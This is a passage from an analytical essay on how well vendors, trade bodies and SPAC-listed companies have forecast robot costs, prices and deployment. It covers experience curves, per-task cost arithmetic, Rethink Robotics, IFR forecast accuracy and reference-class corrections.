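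Competition can have a similar effect. Korus noted that robot makers' gross margins had stayed fairly stable while prices halved, which is good evidence that costs had also fallen by 2017. Mou reports that new brands have since cut prices at the expense of profit margins. If so, costs fell by less than prices did, and the underlying learning rate was below 23 percent.

Such price cuts can stop suddenly, as they did for collaborative robots, or cobots, which are light arms that work beside people. In China, makers' average revenue per cobot fell 7.9 percent in 2024 but only 0.35 percent in 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*. A curve fitted to data up to 2024 would have missed this slowdown, which the article attributes to the end of several years of intense price competition.

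### Costs that stay high or rise

Some costs hardly fall however many units a factory makes. *The structure of technological learning* divides the cost of an electrolyzer project into the factory-made stack, which does the chemistry, and everything around it, such as compressors, engineering and construction. These surrounding costs make up most of the total and probably fall more slowly with experience. Much of that experience may not carry over to other countries, because permits, wages and local contractors differ. With rooftop solar, for example, panels are cheap everywhere, but installation and paperwork still cost far more in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

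Electrolyzer projections also repeat ARK's volume error. By 2024, companies had announced projects totaling 520 gigawatts, but only 20 gigawatts, or 4 percent, had reached a final investment decision. Counting the announcements instead of the decisions would have added about 4.7 doublings to a cost forecast. Market surveys in 2023 and 2024 also found higher installed electrolyzer costs in Europe and North America than earlier surveys had, as inflation raised construction costs and developers received real quotes.

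Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs rising with experience. France built 58 similar reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, under one state utility, which gave it close to ideal conditions for learning. Yet the national audit office reported in 2012 that the construction cost per unit of capacity had roughly doubled, after inflation, between the earliest reactors and the last. Going from one reactor to 58 means doubling the total number built almost six times, so the cost rose by about 12 percent with each doubling. Later designs were larger and had to meet stricter safety rules, so France was not building the same product throughout.

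The next French reactor, at Flamanville, did much worse. The utility, EDF, began building it in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024, after about 17 years instead of 5 (a slip ratio of about 3.4), and cost more than €13 billion. South Korea did reduce its reactor costs, according to *The structure of technological learning*, so rising costs aren't inevitable.

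### Lidar

The price of lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to measure distances, fell faster than ARK expected robot prices to fall. Around 2010 a spinning rooftop unit cost about $75,000, and in 2019 Musk dismissed lidar partly because it was expensive. In November 2024 the Chinese maker Hesai announced a car sensor that would cost under $200 in 2025, more than 99.7 percent less than the 2010 unit.

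The price fell from $75,000 to $200, a factor of 375, or about 8.6 halvings. If the industry had made between 1,000 and 10,000 units at the start and about 3 million by 2025, cumulative production doubled 8 to 12 times. The learning rate would then be between 40 and 50 percent, so a rate like ARK's isn't impossible for a machine.

The comparison makes the experience curve look more accurate than it was, though. The old sensor covered every direction, while the cheap one covers only the area in front of it, so a car may need several. Waymo said in January 2017 that it had cut the cost of its own lidar by 90 percent, when it had at most a few hundred cars, so the savings came from redesign rather than mass production.

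Lidar also started from almost nothing, so its production could double many times in fifteen years. Even at the 21 percent price drop per doubling that factory robots achieved, 8 to 12 doublings would have cut its price by 85 to 94 percent. Makers have built so few humanoids that their production could also double many times, but humanoids are built more like factory arms, which are also full of motors, gears and metal.

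One vendor predicted the price of lidar well but was about nine years early. In January 2016 the California company Quanergy announced a sensor with no moving parts that would cost $250 in volume. Quanergy filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, and a different company met that price.

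## Is the purchase price the cost that decides adoption?

An accurate forecast of a robot's price can still lead to a wrong forecast of its deployment. The price covers only the machine, but an employer choosing between a robot and a person compares the cost of finished work. That cost also depends on installation, repairs, support staff, the robot's working life, its speed and how often it fails. According to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*, the research firm IDTechEx expects the average humanoid to cost $37,000 by 2030, down from $114,700 in 2024, but warns that payback won't improve at the same rate.

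### From an hour of running to a finished task

The calculation starts with the cost of running the robot for an hour:

cost per hour = system cost ÷ hours worked over the robot's life + repairs per hour + support staff per hour

A slow robot needs more hours for the same job, and some attempts fail, so

cost per finished task = cost per hour × hours per task + failure rate × cost of a failure

In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) estimated the hourly cost of a robotic arm that assembles industrial parts. The arm, with its gripper and controller, cost $30,000 in 2022. Mounting hardware, safety documents and consumables raised that to about $40,000, and another $20,000 for engineers, tooling and contingencies brought the installed system to $60,000. Over a working life of 20,000 hours, that is $3 an hour.

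The arm worked at about a quarter of a person's speed, so it takes four hours and costs $12 to do what a person does in one hour. If it runs for 24 hours, it does as much work as a person does in six hours, or 75 percent of an eight-hour shift.

On these figures, the arm costs less than assembly workers' wages in every high-wage country examined and is near break-even in China and Mexico. The jobs did not need the cameras or custom-built work cells that many installations require. The calculation also leaves out repairs and support staff, and Haddadin invented the arm.

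### What a vendor's calculation leaves out

A vendor-style calculation would count only the $30,000 price and assume round-the-clock use, which gives a cost of $1.50 an hour and makes one arm appear to replace three people on eight-hour shifts. The table adds the missing costs one at a time. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that annual repairs cost 10 percent of the $40,000 hardware bill and that every 20 arms need one technician at $40 an hour.

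| Costs included | Per hour of running | Per hour of a person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, at human speed | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Ancillary hardware | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Installation | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Actual speed | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Repairs | $3.46 | $13.83 |
| Support staff | $5.46 | $21.83 |

The final cost is almost 15 times the vendor's figure. Speed accounts for a factor of 4, installation and ancillary hardware for a factor of 2, and repairs and support for a factor of 1.8. Speed matters most because it multiplies every other cost. For example, the technician adds $2 to each hour the robot runs, and the robot needs four hours to do what a person does in one, so the technician adds $8 to the cost of that work.

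The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from $21.83.

| Change | Per hour of a person's work |
|---|---|
| The arm costs half as much | $18.83 |
| The arm is free | $15.83 |
| One technician looks after 40 arms | $17.83 |
| The system lasts 40,000 hours | $15.83 |
| The arm works at half a person's speed | $10.91 |
| The arm works one shift a day for four years | $46.00 |

Doubling the arm's speed would save more than getting the arm for free. The cost also depends heavily on working hours. A vendor that assumes round-the-clock use is assuming that the factory has enough work for three shifts and someone on duty at night to clear jams. A factory that runs one shift and stops making the product after four years gets only 8,000 hours from the arm and spreads each year's repair bill over 2,000 hours instead of 8,760.

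### When a robot is cheap enough

In *Takeoff in robotics will power the next productivity surge in manufacturing* (Robohub, 2015), BCG estimated that manufacturers would start investing more in robots once a system cost 15 percent less to own and operate than a worker cost to employ. BCG put spot welding in US car plants well past that point, at $8 an hour for a robot and $25 for a person.

For a worker who costs $25 an hour, the threshold is $21.25. Voigt and Haddadin's arm is well below it at $12 and just above it at $21.83, so the decision to buy depends on two costs that their calculation omits. Agility's Digit rents for roughly $100,000 a year, including maintenance, which comes to $25 an hour over two shifts. Compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour, a Digit would meet the threshold only if it worked about as fast as that person.

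BCG's forecast depended more on performance than on price. It expected the price of a spot welder to fall by 22 percent between 2014 and 2025, and robots' speed and flexibility to improve by about 5 percent a year, which compounds to 71 percent over eleven years. Together, these changes would cut the cost of a given amount of work by 54 percent, and performance would account for about two thirds of the decline (measured in logarithms).

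Even a low failure rate can cancel a robot's savings. In one of Voigt and Haddadin's tests, the arm assembled a 12-part gripper for a bottling line in 4 minutes 20 seconds, while a person took 65 seconds. The person's work costs 45 cents at $25 an hour, and the arm's costs 39 cents at $5.46 an hour. If each failure ruined $5 of parts, a failure rate just above 1 percent would make the arm more expensive than a person who made no such mistakes.

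The arm completed all 50 test assemblies, but its true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The test is therefore too short to show whether the arm would pay for itself under these assumptions.

### Epoch AI's task-by-task evaluation

Epoch AI's February 2026 evaluation is the best source for real speeds and failure rates across many jobs. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated 14 tasks for autonomous robots of any shape. They judged that two tasks were in commercial production, two were in pilot deployment, three worked in the lab, and seven were further behind. The table shows seven of the 14 tasks.

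| Task | Stage | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Commercial production | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Works in the lab | Over 95% in a one-hour demonstration | 4 times slower |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on jeans | About 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans |
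| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; videos sped up as much as 10 times |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3 to 5 times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Nobody has tried the full task | 27 seconds per plug in an easier test |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |

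The cheapest robots in the evaluation aren't the ones doing the most work. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and works in commercial warehouses, apparently faster than people. A $13,500 Unitree humanoid spilled water on the floor while watering plants in a demonstration. A low price does help when the robot can do the job. The underwater inspection robot Hydrus costs $45,000, while its competitors cost more than $1 million, and it has been in commercial use for several years.

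Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, so they don't think speed is the main obstacle. But 20 hours at a third of human speed produces only 83 percent of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, and at a tenth it produces 25 percent. Their argument is stronger for homes, where the owner can leave the robot to fold laundry all afternoon.

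They consider the main obstacle to be poor transfer, meaning that a robot struggles with objects, places and tasks it wasn't trained on. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers trained for one task in one setting. The owner of a robot with poor transfer also has to pay for setup again whenever the work changes.

In public places, failures can cost more than the work earns. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 food deliveries by a sidewalk robot with each of seven navigation methods, and every method lost money. The most successful one delivered 70 percent of the orders on time and unspoiled but lost $28.40 a run, about half of which was the expected cost of injuring pedestrians. A method that barely moved the robot lost $15.75 a run. The injury estimate is rough because it adapts data from vehicle crashes to a much lighter machine.

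### Baxter, the cheap robot that factories didn't want

Brooks's company Rethink Robotics tested whether a low price was enough. It launched the two-armed Baxter in 2012 at $22,000, according to Scientific American's *Need a Hug?*, and later charged about $25,000. CBS called it "a $3-an-hour worker", including power and programming costs, as Asian Robotics Review recalled. A plastics factory in Connecticut that was considering a Baxter paid $9 an hour for a temporary worker to stack and pack cups (MishTalk). At $3 an hour, Baxter would save 67 percent, more than four times BCG's threshold, but only if it worked as fast as the temp. At a third of that speed, it would save nothing.

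Programming was also supposed to be cheap. Brooks said a factory worker could set up a new task "in just a few minutes" by moving the robot's arm through it (World Economic Forum's *The robot that learns on the job* (2013)).

Crowe (2018) reported in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* that Rethink had sold about 1,000 robots by September 2015, many of them to universities. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light robot arms, had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year. Universal's arms cost more. They started at around $50,000, while Sawyer, Rethink's one-armed successor to Baxter, sold for around $26,000 with accessories, according to *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Rethink closed in October 2018 after raising about $150 million.

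The low price was part of the problem. Rethink put springs in the joints, which made the robots safer around people and let it use cheaper motors and gearboxes, but also made the arms less precise. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload its machines, but the robots missed their target positions and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. In terms of the formulas, Rethink cut the system cost but raised the failure rate and the cost of support.

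Numatic Engineering, a California distributor, sold no robots in its first year with Rethink, then sold 18 in its first year with Universal. Numatic now sells Universal's robots, which may bias its account, but the sales totals are consistent with it.

Quick retraining was worth less to manufacturers than Rethink expected. Paul Maeder, an early investor and board member, told ASME that manufacturers don't move their production lines often and cared little how fast they could retrain a robot. Hundreds of research labs bought Rethink's Baxter, which cost nearly four times less than a comparable Japanese robot (CoRo Blog's *What’s the legacy of Rethink Robotics?*). A lab teaching students doesn't need to beat a worker's cost per task, so the purchase price matters more.

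Universal sold fewer robot arms than BCG's cost comparison implied. BCG estimated that in US electronics assembly, a Universal arm cost $4 an hour and a worker $24. If that had been the whole cost, electronics makers would have rushed to buy the arms. But Universal's total sales by the end of 2015 equaled about 4 percent of the roughly 200,000 robots that factories bought in 2014 alone.

### Could better AI cut the rest of the bill?

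The best counterargument is that AI may cut the cost of programming, integration and support. In Voigt and Haddadin's example, everything except the arm makes up half of the installed cost. That share is probably larger when a job needs cameras and custom tooling. A robot that learned new jobs by itself would also suit small factories that change products too often to automate now.

The saving could be large for those factories. If a factory changes products every 2,000 running hours and spends the example's $10,000 on engineering each time, the nine extra setups over 20,000 hours would add $18 to the cost of doing an hour of a person's work. In their most complicated test, a person spent about 8 hours teaching the arm 172 positions, and the arm then spent about 3 hours learning the movements that involve contact. At the $100 an hour that the example implies for engineers, those 11 hours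 would cost $1,100, and nine extra setups at that price would add only $2.

This is good evidence that programming is getting cheaper, but weaker evidence that general-purpose AI is the reason. The arm succeeded at all 22 insertion tasks in the main experiment because the researchers gave it a detailed model of how insertion works. Standard learning algorithms without that model averaged at most 46 percent success, and their failed attempts broke parts. The method also needs fixtures that hold every part in a known place, and the study doesn't cover feeding parts to the arm. Better software wouldn't remove the need to mount and wire the machine.

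General robot models are improving, but they remain unreliable at new jobs. Voigt and Haddadin cite a September 2026 result in which Figure's robots completed 56 percent of household tasks in homes they had not seen before. In an industrial contest on inserting connectors, reported the same month, nine of the ten best teams still combined AI vision with conventional force control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a skills test for humanoids said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots without a sense of touch could do. But training them still required a person to operate the robot by remote control hundreds of times for each task.

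AI may also reduce the need for human supervisors. Anthropic, which sells AI models, found that its newer models are better at noticing when a robot's next action will fail. A supervising model still makes the robot perform slightly worse overall, although the strongest models help on tasks the robot can't do alone. If such supervision let one technician look after 50 arms instead of 20, doing an hour of a person's work in the example would cost $4.80 less.

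The strongest evidence comes from commercial use. Rivière and Denain report that by early 2026, robots from DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99 percent passed quality checks. That is about 220 towels per client per day, which a person taking ten seconds per towel could fold in under 40 minutes.

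## Does having a stake explain the errors?

Rethink's investors put their own money behind the forecast that factories would want its cheap robots. They stood to gain if other people believed it, but they evidently believed it too. A forecaster with a stake can be wrong because it misjudges the work or because it overstates on purpose, in which case it is withholding a more accurate forecast.

### Honest error and deliberate overstatement

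In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named people's honest tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take the planning fallacy. People imagine each step going as intended and neglect how long similar projects took. In a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students with no investors to persuade expected to need 34 days on average to finish a thesis and took 56, a slip ratio of about 1.6.

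Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, uses the term strategic misrepresentation for deliberate errors, in which promoters understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. In 2002 he and two colleagues examined 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than forecast, the average overrun across all the projects was 28 percent, and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have erred in both directions and learned from their mistakes. But the planning fallacy, which is unintentional, also makes forecasts too optimistic and persists despite experience. Martin Wachs had more direct evidence from the 1980s, when transport planners told him they had altered forecasts to suit their employers.

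Selection can produce optimism without dishonesty. If ten honest teams ask for money and the investor picks the boldest forecast, that forecast will probably be too optimistic, even if the ten forecasts are right on average.

Three kinds of evidence would help to separate honest error from overstatement.

| Evidence | If the error is honest | If the vendor overstates on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The company's private plans | As optimistic as its public forecasts | More cautious |
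| Anonymous answers from the same executives | The same dates | Later dates |
| Forecasts after the incentive has gone | Just as bold | More cautious, or none |

Musk's public forecast for Optimus in 2025 looks like an honest error, because Tesla's internal target, which it missed by a wide margin, was even higher. This isn't conclusive, because managers often set internal targets higher than they expect to reach. McKinsey's surveys are some evidence that vendors publicly forecast earlier dates than they expect, since industry decision-makers expected robotaxis much later than Musk did. But the respondents may not be the people who make the public forecasts.

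### A trade body's forecasts

If having a stake were enough to make a forecast poor, the IFR's forecasts of factory robot sales would be poor. The federation calls itself "the voice of the global robotics industry", and its members include the manufacturers. Its president in 2017 ran the American business of the robot maker KUKA, and its president in 2023 was head of marketing and sales at ABB Robotics. IFR's *Introduction* (2019) lists manufacturers' opinions among the inputs to the forecasts, along with economic conditions and technical progress.

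Each autumn the IFR forecasts robot installations for the current year. *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (IFR, September 2025) forecast 575,000 for 2025, and the count came to 603,000. The table compares seven such forecasts with the IFR's own counts.

| Year | Forecast that autumn | Count | Count compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 346,000 | 381,000 | +10% |
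| 2019 | 421,000 | 381,000 | −9% |
| 2021 | 435,000 | 517,000 | +19% |
| 2022 | almost 570,000 | 553,000 | −3% |
| 2023 | over 590,000 | 541,000 | −8% |
| 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | 0% |
| 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | +5% |

The IFR's forecasts were off by about 8 percent on average, while assuming that each year would match the last count would have produced an average error of more than 13 percent. The counts were on average 2 percent above the forecasts, so the IFR did not inflate its forecasts. However, these forecasts are easier to make because three quarters of the year has passed by the time they appear.

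The 2023 miss looks most like wishful thinking. Bill (2023), in *President's Report*, acknowledged that the IFR's survey showed Chinese orders falling in the first half of the year. The IFR still projected 10 percent growth in China and 7 percent worldwide because it expected factories to install robots they had ordered in 2022. China's market instead shrank for the first time since 2009, according to the IFR's *Foreword WR 2024 Industrial Robots* (2024).

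The IFR also forecasts three years ahead, and there it has been too optimistic.

| Forecast made | For | Forecast | Count | Count compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | 384,000 | −26% |
| 2018 | 2021 | about 630,000 | 517,000 | −18% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | −5% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | 542,000 | +8% |
| 2022 | 2025 | almost 700,000 | 603,000 | −14% |

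Four of the five forecasts were too high, and the counts fell short by 11 percent on average. The pandemic explains some of the 2020 error. A sixth forecast will probably be too high as well. IFR's *Foreword WR Industrial Robots 2023* (2023) predicted 718,000 robots for 2026, but IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000.

The errors seem to follow the market's recent past. After several years of fast growth, IFR's *How robots conquer industry worldwide* (2017) projected 15 percent growth a year, which was far too high. In October 2021, after sales had been flat or falling, IFR's *IFR presents World Robotics 2021 reports* (2021) forecast that the market would reach 500,000 robots in 2024, but it passed that number the same year the forecast was made. In 2024, after a small decline, the IFR forecast 601,600 robots for 2027, but factories installed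 more than that in 2025. If the IFR had inflated its forecasts to help its members, it would have done so after bad years too. It seems more likely that the forecasters assumed recent conditions would last.

The same record looks worse when measured in time. IFR's *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018) forecast more than 600,000 installations for 2021. *World Robotics 2022 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2022) moved that mark to 2023, and *World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2023) moved it to 2024. Factories reached it in 2025, four years late. The slip ratio of about 2.2 is roughly the same as that of the median self-driving promise. In a slow-growing market, a volume error of 18 percent can equal several years of growth, so comparisons between forecasters should use the same measure for all of them.

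The IFR also produces the counts used to judge its forecasts. Its forecast for 2025 was 5 percent too low by its own count but 5 percent too high by Interact Analysis' lower count. The two organizations may define a robot differently, so Interact's count may not be a fair test either.

### Why the federation does better than executives

How far ahead they forecast explains little of the difference between executives' errors and the IFR's. Executives have missed fleet sizes by factors of 3 to 500, sometimes within a year, while the IFR's worst three-year forecast was too high by a factor of 1.4. It helps that the IFR forecasts sales of a product that factories have bought for decades, so its forecasts can come true without any new invention. It also forecasts the total for all manufacturers, which doesn't change when one company takes a customer from another.

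The IFR also prints last year's count in the same report as its new forecast, so readers can check its accuracy every year, whereas Tesla's quarterly report gives no number for Optimus. Parts makers and firms that install robots read the IFR's forecast and may use it to decide how much to build or how many people to hire. If it is too high, the IFR's own members are left with unsold stock. Investors in a young robot company, by contrast, may benefit from a bold forecast because it may raise the price of shares they already own.

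One trade body can't show which of these differences matters most, but the IFR's record does show that forecasters with a stake aren't always wrong. ARK and BCG also both had something to sell, and only ARK was far off on factory robots.

A stake can also make a forecaster too cautious. The IFR's *Press conference on World Robotics 2025* (September 2025) described true multipurpose humanoids as "far off yet". That may well be right, but the IFR's president at the time was an adviser to FANUC, which makes robotic arms that humanoids would compete with.

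### Companies that list through a blank-check firm

Finance offers a larger test, in companies that go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC, or blank-check company, raises money from the public before it has a business, then looks for a private company to merge with. Its shareholders vote on the merger, and the sponsors who set it up are rewarded only if the merger goes through. The private company wants a high price, so both it and the sponsors gain from a bold revenue projection.

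*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers about two decades of SPAC mergers. Four fifths of the mergers came with at least one financial projection, and these projections extended almost four years ahead on average. The companies had met 35 percent of the revenue projections that were old enough to check.

The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* separates the forecasts by horizon. Companies met 42 percent of 102 one-year forecasts and 21 percent of 39 two-year forecasts. An unbiased forecaster would meet about half. Bad luck could explain the one-year shortfall, but not the two-year one. As with the IFR, the bias appears at longer horizons.

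Most mergers were too recent to score this way, so the study also compared projected growth with what other companies had achieved. The SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116 percent a year. Companies that had recently listed through an initial public offering (IPO) grew by 41 percent, and a matched group of public companies grew by 36 percent. Over four years, growth of 116 percent a year multiplies revenue by 22, while 41 percent multiplies it by 4.

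The best evidence on motive is what the companies did after the merger. Only 38 percent gave any forecast in the following year, and those forecasts covered an average of 0.61 years. The businesses were the same and their future was hardly clearer, but they no longer needed shareholders' votes. This suggests they had forecast so far ahead before the merger because it helped close the deal. It doesn't show that they disbelieved their numbers. Listed companies seldom forecast more than a year or two ahead, and the newly listed ones may have adopted that habit. Companies run by honest optimists may also be more likely to choose a SPAC.

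Companies that merged with first-time sponsors missed their forecasts by more than companies whose sponsors had done several deals. This suggests that concern for reputation limits optimism, since a sponsor who plans another deal needs investors to trust the next projection.

Dambra, Even-Tov and George (2021), in *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*, studied how investors responded to projections in 142 mergers between 2010 and 2020. The more growth a company projected, the more its SPAC's shares rose in the five days around the presentation. Small investors traded more when the projection was bolder, but institutions did not. The boldest projections were also the most inflated, and those companies' shares did worst over the next six, 12 and 24 months. The sponsors had already received their reward by the time the shares underperformed.

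Robotics and lidar companies used this route heavily in 2020 and 2021.

| Company | Product | Revenue projected at the merger | Later revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne | Lidar | About $680 million in 2024 | $44 million in 2022 | Merged with its rival Ouster in 2023 |
| Luminar | Lidar | About $840 million in 2025 | About $75 million in 2024 | Filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 |
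| Berkshire Grey | Warehouse robots | More than $900 million in 2025 | $66 million in 2022 | SoftBank bought it in 2023 |

Quanergy, which had promised a $250 lidar, listed through a SPAC in February 2022 and was bankrupt by December. Notable failures like this one are weak evidence of how often such companies fail. Symbotic, which automates warehouses, also listed through a SPAC in 2022, and its revenue passed $1 billion the next year, mostly from Walmart.

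Aurora announced its SPAC deal in July 2021, the same month it made the driverless truck forecast that it later missed. It met the forecast it made in 2024 as a listed company, but that forecast was much easier to meet because the trucks were almost ready.

### What the law protects

Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors usually can't sue a listed company over a missed forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave a meaningful warning about what might go wrong. Without such a warning, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The federal appeals court that covers California treats these as separate defenses, so a court may dismiss a case because the warning was good enough, without finding out whether the speaker believed the forecast.

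Congress left IPOs out of this protection because it doubted the information private companies would give. The protection still covered SPAC mergers, which is one reason they came with so many projections. In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, raised the legal risk of projections in SPAC deals, which narrowed the gap with IPOs, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026). Agility chose a SPAC merger after that change, so it has more reason to be careful with its projections than Velodyne had.

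The protection has helped Tesla. In 2021 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit over the company's statements that it was on track to meet its 2017 production target for the Model 3. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, treating the timelines as protected forecasts and some of the other claims as puffery, meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on.

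Judges have been less forgiving of claims about the present. In a separate case, customers complained that Tesla had said from 2016 that its cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers replied that missing an ambitious long-term goal isn't fraud. Another San Francisco judge let the case go ahead in 2024 and a year later allowed buyers in California to sue as a group. In December 2025 an administrative judge in California found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misled customers about what the cars could do. Tesla then stopped using the name Autopilot in its marketing there.

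The harshest outcome involved Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen trucks that went public through a SPAC in 2020. Nikola published a video of a truck that seemed to drive under its own power but was rolling down a hill. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022 for misleading small investors about what the company had already achieved. President Trump pardoned Milton in 2025.

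A company therefore takes a much bigger legal risk when it misstates how many robots work for customers today than when it forecasts a number for 2028. The rewards also favor bold forecasts, because the share price can rise on the day of the announcement and the miss comes years later. Musk's 2025 pay package partly corrects this. A forecast can help Tesla reach the market value required for each installment, but each installment also requires an operating result, such as delivering a million robots.

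### Talk that costs nothing

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an expert who knows a fact and sends a message to a listener, who then acts on it. The expert wants the listener to act as if the fact were somewhat different, and faces no direct penalty for misleading the listener. The further apart their interests are, the less the listener can learn from the message.

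Suppose a robot will be ready at some point in the next ten years, with every date equally likely, and only the vendor knows when. The buyer wants to plan for the true date, but the vendor wants the buyer to plan for a somewhat earlier one. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the date the buyer plans for and the date that party prefers. The table shows the most information the vendor can credibly give the buyer.

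| How much earlier the vendor wants the buyer to plan | What the vendor can convey |
|---|---|
| Not at all | The exact date |
| 6 months | Within 5.3 years, between 5.3 and 8.7, or later |
| 1 year | Within 7 years, or later |
| 2.5 years or more | Nothing |

The one-year case, in which the vendor wants the buyer to plan for a date one year too early, shows why. If the vendor says "soon", the buyer knows only that the robot will arrive within seven years and plans for the middle of that range, year 3.5. If the vendor says "late", the buyer plans for year 8.5. A vendor whose robot will be ready in exactly seven years wants the buyer to plan for year 6, which is 2.5 years from either plan, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers "soon" if the robot will be ready earlier and "late" if it will be ready later, so it has no reason to use the wrong word. More precise forecasts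 would not stay truthful, because if buyers took exact dates literally, every vendor would name a date a year too early, and buyers would stop believing them.

In this model, vendors prefer to say "soon", which covers seven years, while "late" covers only three. Their bad news is therefore more precise than their good news. By that logic, Musk's warning that early Optimus output would be "quite slow" deserves more weight than the target of a million robots a year.

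In the model, buyers know the vendor's interest and allow for it, so on average they are not misled. The small investors in the SPAC study did not behave this way. When some listeners take claims at face value, a vendor gains by exaggerating, and a careful listener has to work out how much of the claim is exaggeration aimed at those listeners.

Crawford and Sobel's result also applies only when making a claim costs the speaker nothing. Tesla stopped building two car models at Fremont to make room for Optimus, which cost far more than issuing a press release. That is evidence that Tesla expects to sell the robots, but weaker evidence of when.

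## How much to discount a vendor's claim

One way to discount a vendor's forecast is to find out how far similar claims missed in the past and correct the new one by that much. The forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever sets this vendor apart from other vendors.

### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky suggested this approach in 1979, in the work that named the planning fallacy. People who plan a project usually reason from its own details, which the two researchers called the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out.

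Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, lists how far each one missed its forecast, and uses those misses to correct the new forecast. If half of past rail projects ran at least 30 percent over budget, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 30 percent. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, wrote that the method avoids human biases "by cutting directly to outcomes". Kahneman called it "the single most important piece of advice" on forecasting accurately, according to Saïd Business School's profile *Bent Flyvbjerg*.

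*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies of the method, which corrects estimates using past overruns. Most of the comparisons favored it. For 420 completed building projects in Turkey, the correction brought estimates closer to the actual cost. A related study found that the method did best early in a project, while simple regression did better once the design was finished. The correction should therefore be most useful for robots whose design is still changing. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to switch to the method, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate.

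Critics argue that overruns come mainly from complexity and uncertainty, not from bias, and that some estimators are too pessimistic. The cause matters less to a buyer than to a manager, because the average past error includes every cause, but it helps predict whether the errors will continue.

### The Treasury's uplifts

The UK Treasury publishes standard corrections for public projects, known as optimism-bias uplifts. The ranges in its *Optimism Bias* come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald of past projects.

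| Type of project | Add to duration | Add to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 10–54% | 10–200% |

Equipment and development projects are the closest match for robots because they include manufactured equipment, software and leading-edge work. The upper figure is the average past error, not the worst case, and was measured when officials had drawn up only an outline business case. Planners start from the upper figure and reduce it only as far as they can show, with independent checks, that they have dealt with the usual causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, planners extend a specialist building's 28-month schedule to 39 months, then reduce it to 36 to reflect good risk management.

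In October 2026, Tesla promised to deliver Optimus to outside companies around the end of 2027, about 14 months later. Adding 54 percent makes that 22 months, or August 2028. That date is probably still too early, since the typical self-driving promise took about twice as long as the company said. A company developing a humanoid also can't be sure that anyone can make it, as a public body buying equipment usually can. HM Treasury warns that projects at an earlier stage may need larger uplifts.

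Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), departments should measure their own past forecast errors and use the generic uplifts only if they have no such data.

### From a list of slips to a probability

An uplift gives a later date, but a buyer often needs to know how likely delivery is by a particular date. The buyer can estimate this from the sixteen self-driving promises scored earlier, by dividing the number kept within a given multiple of the promised time by all sixteen, including those never kept.

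| Time allowed, as a multiple of the time promised | All 16 promises | Only the 13 kept | The 9 for a new kind of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 31% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 22% |
| 3 | 69% | 85% | 56% |
| 5 | 75% | 92% | 67% |

Leaving out the three unmet promises makes vendors look much more reliable. The last column covers only promises to launch something the company was not close to doing, such as Musk's 2019 promise of robotaxis, so it excludes expansions of an existing service and launches with vehicles that were nearly ready.

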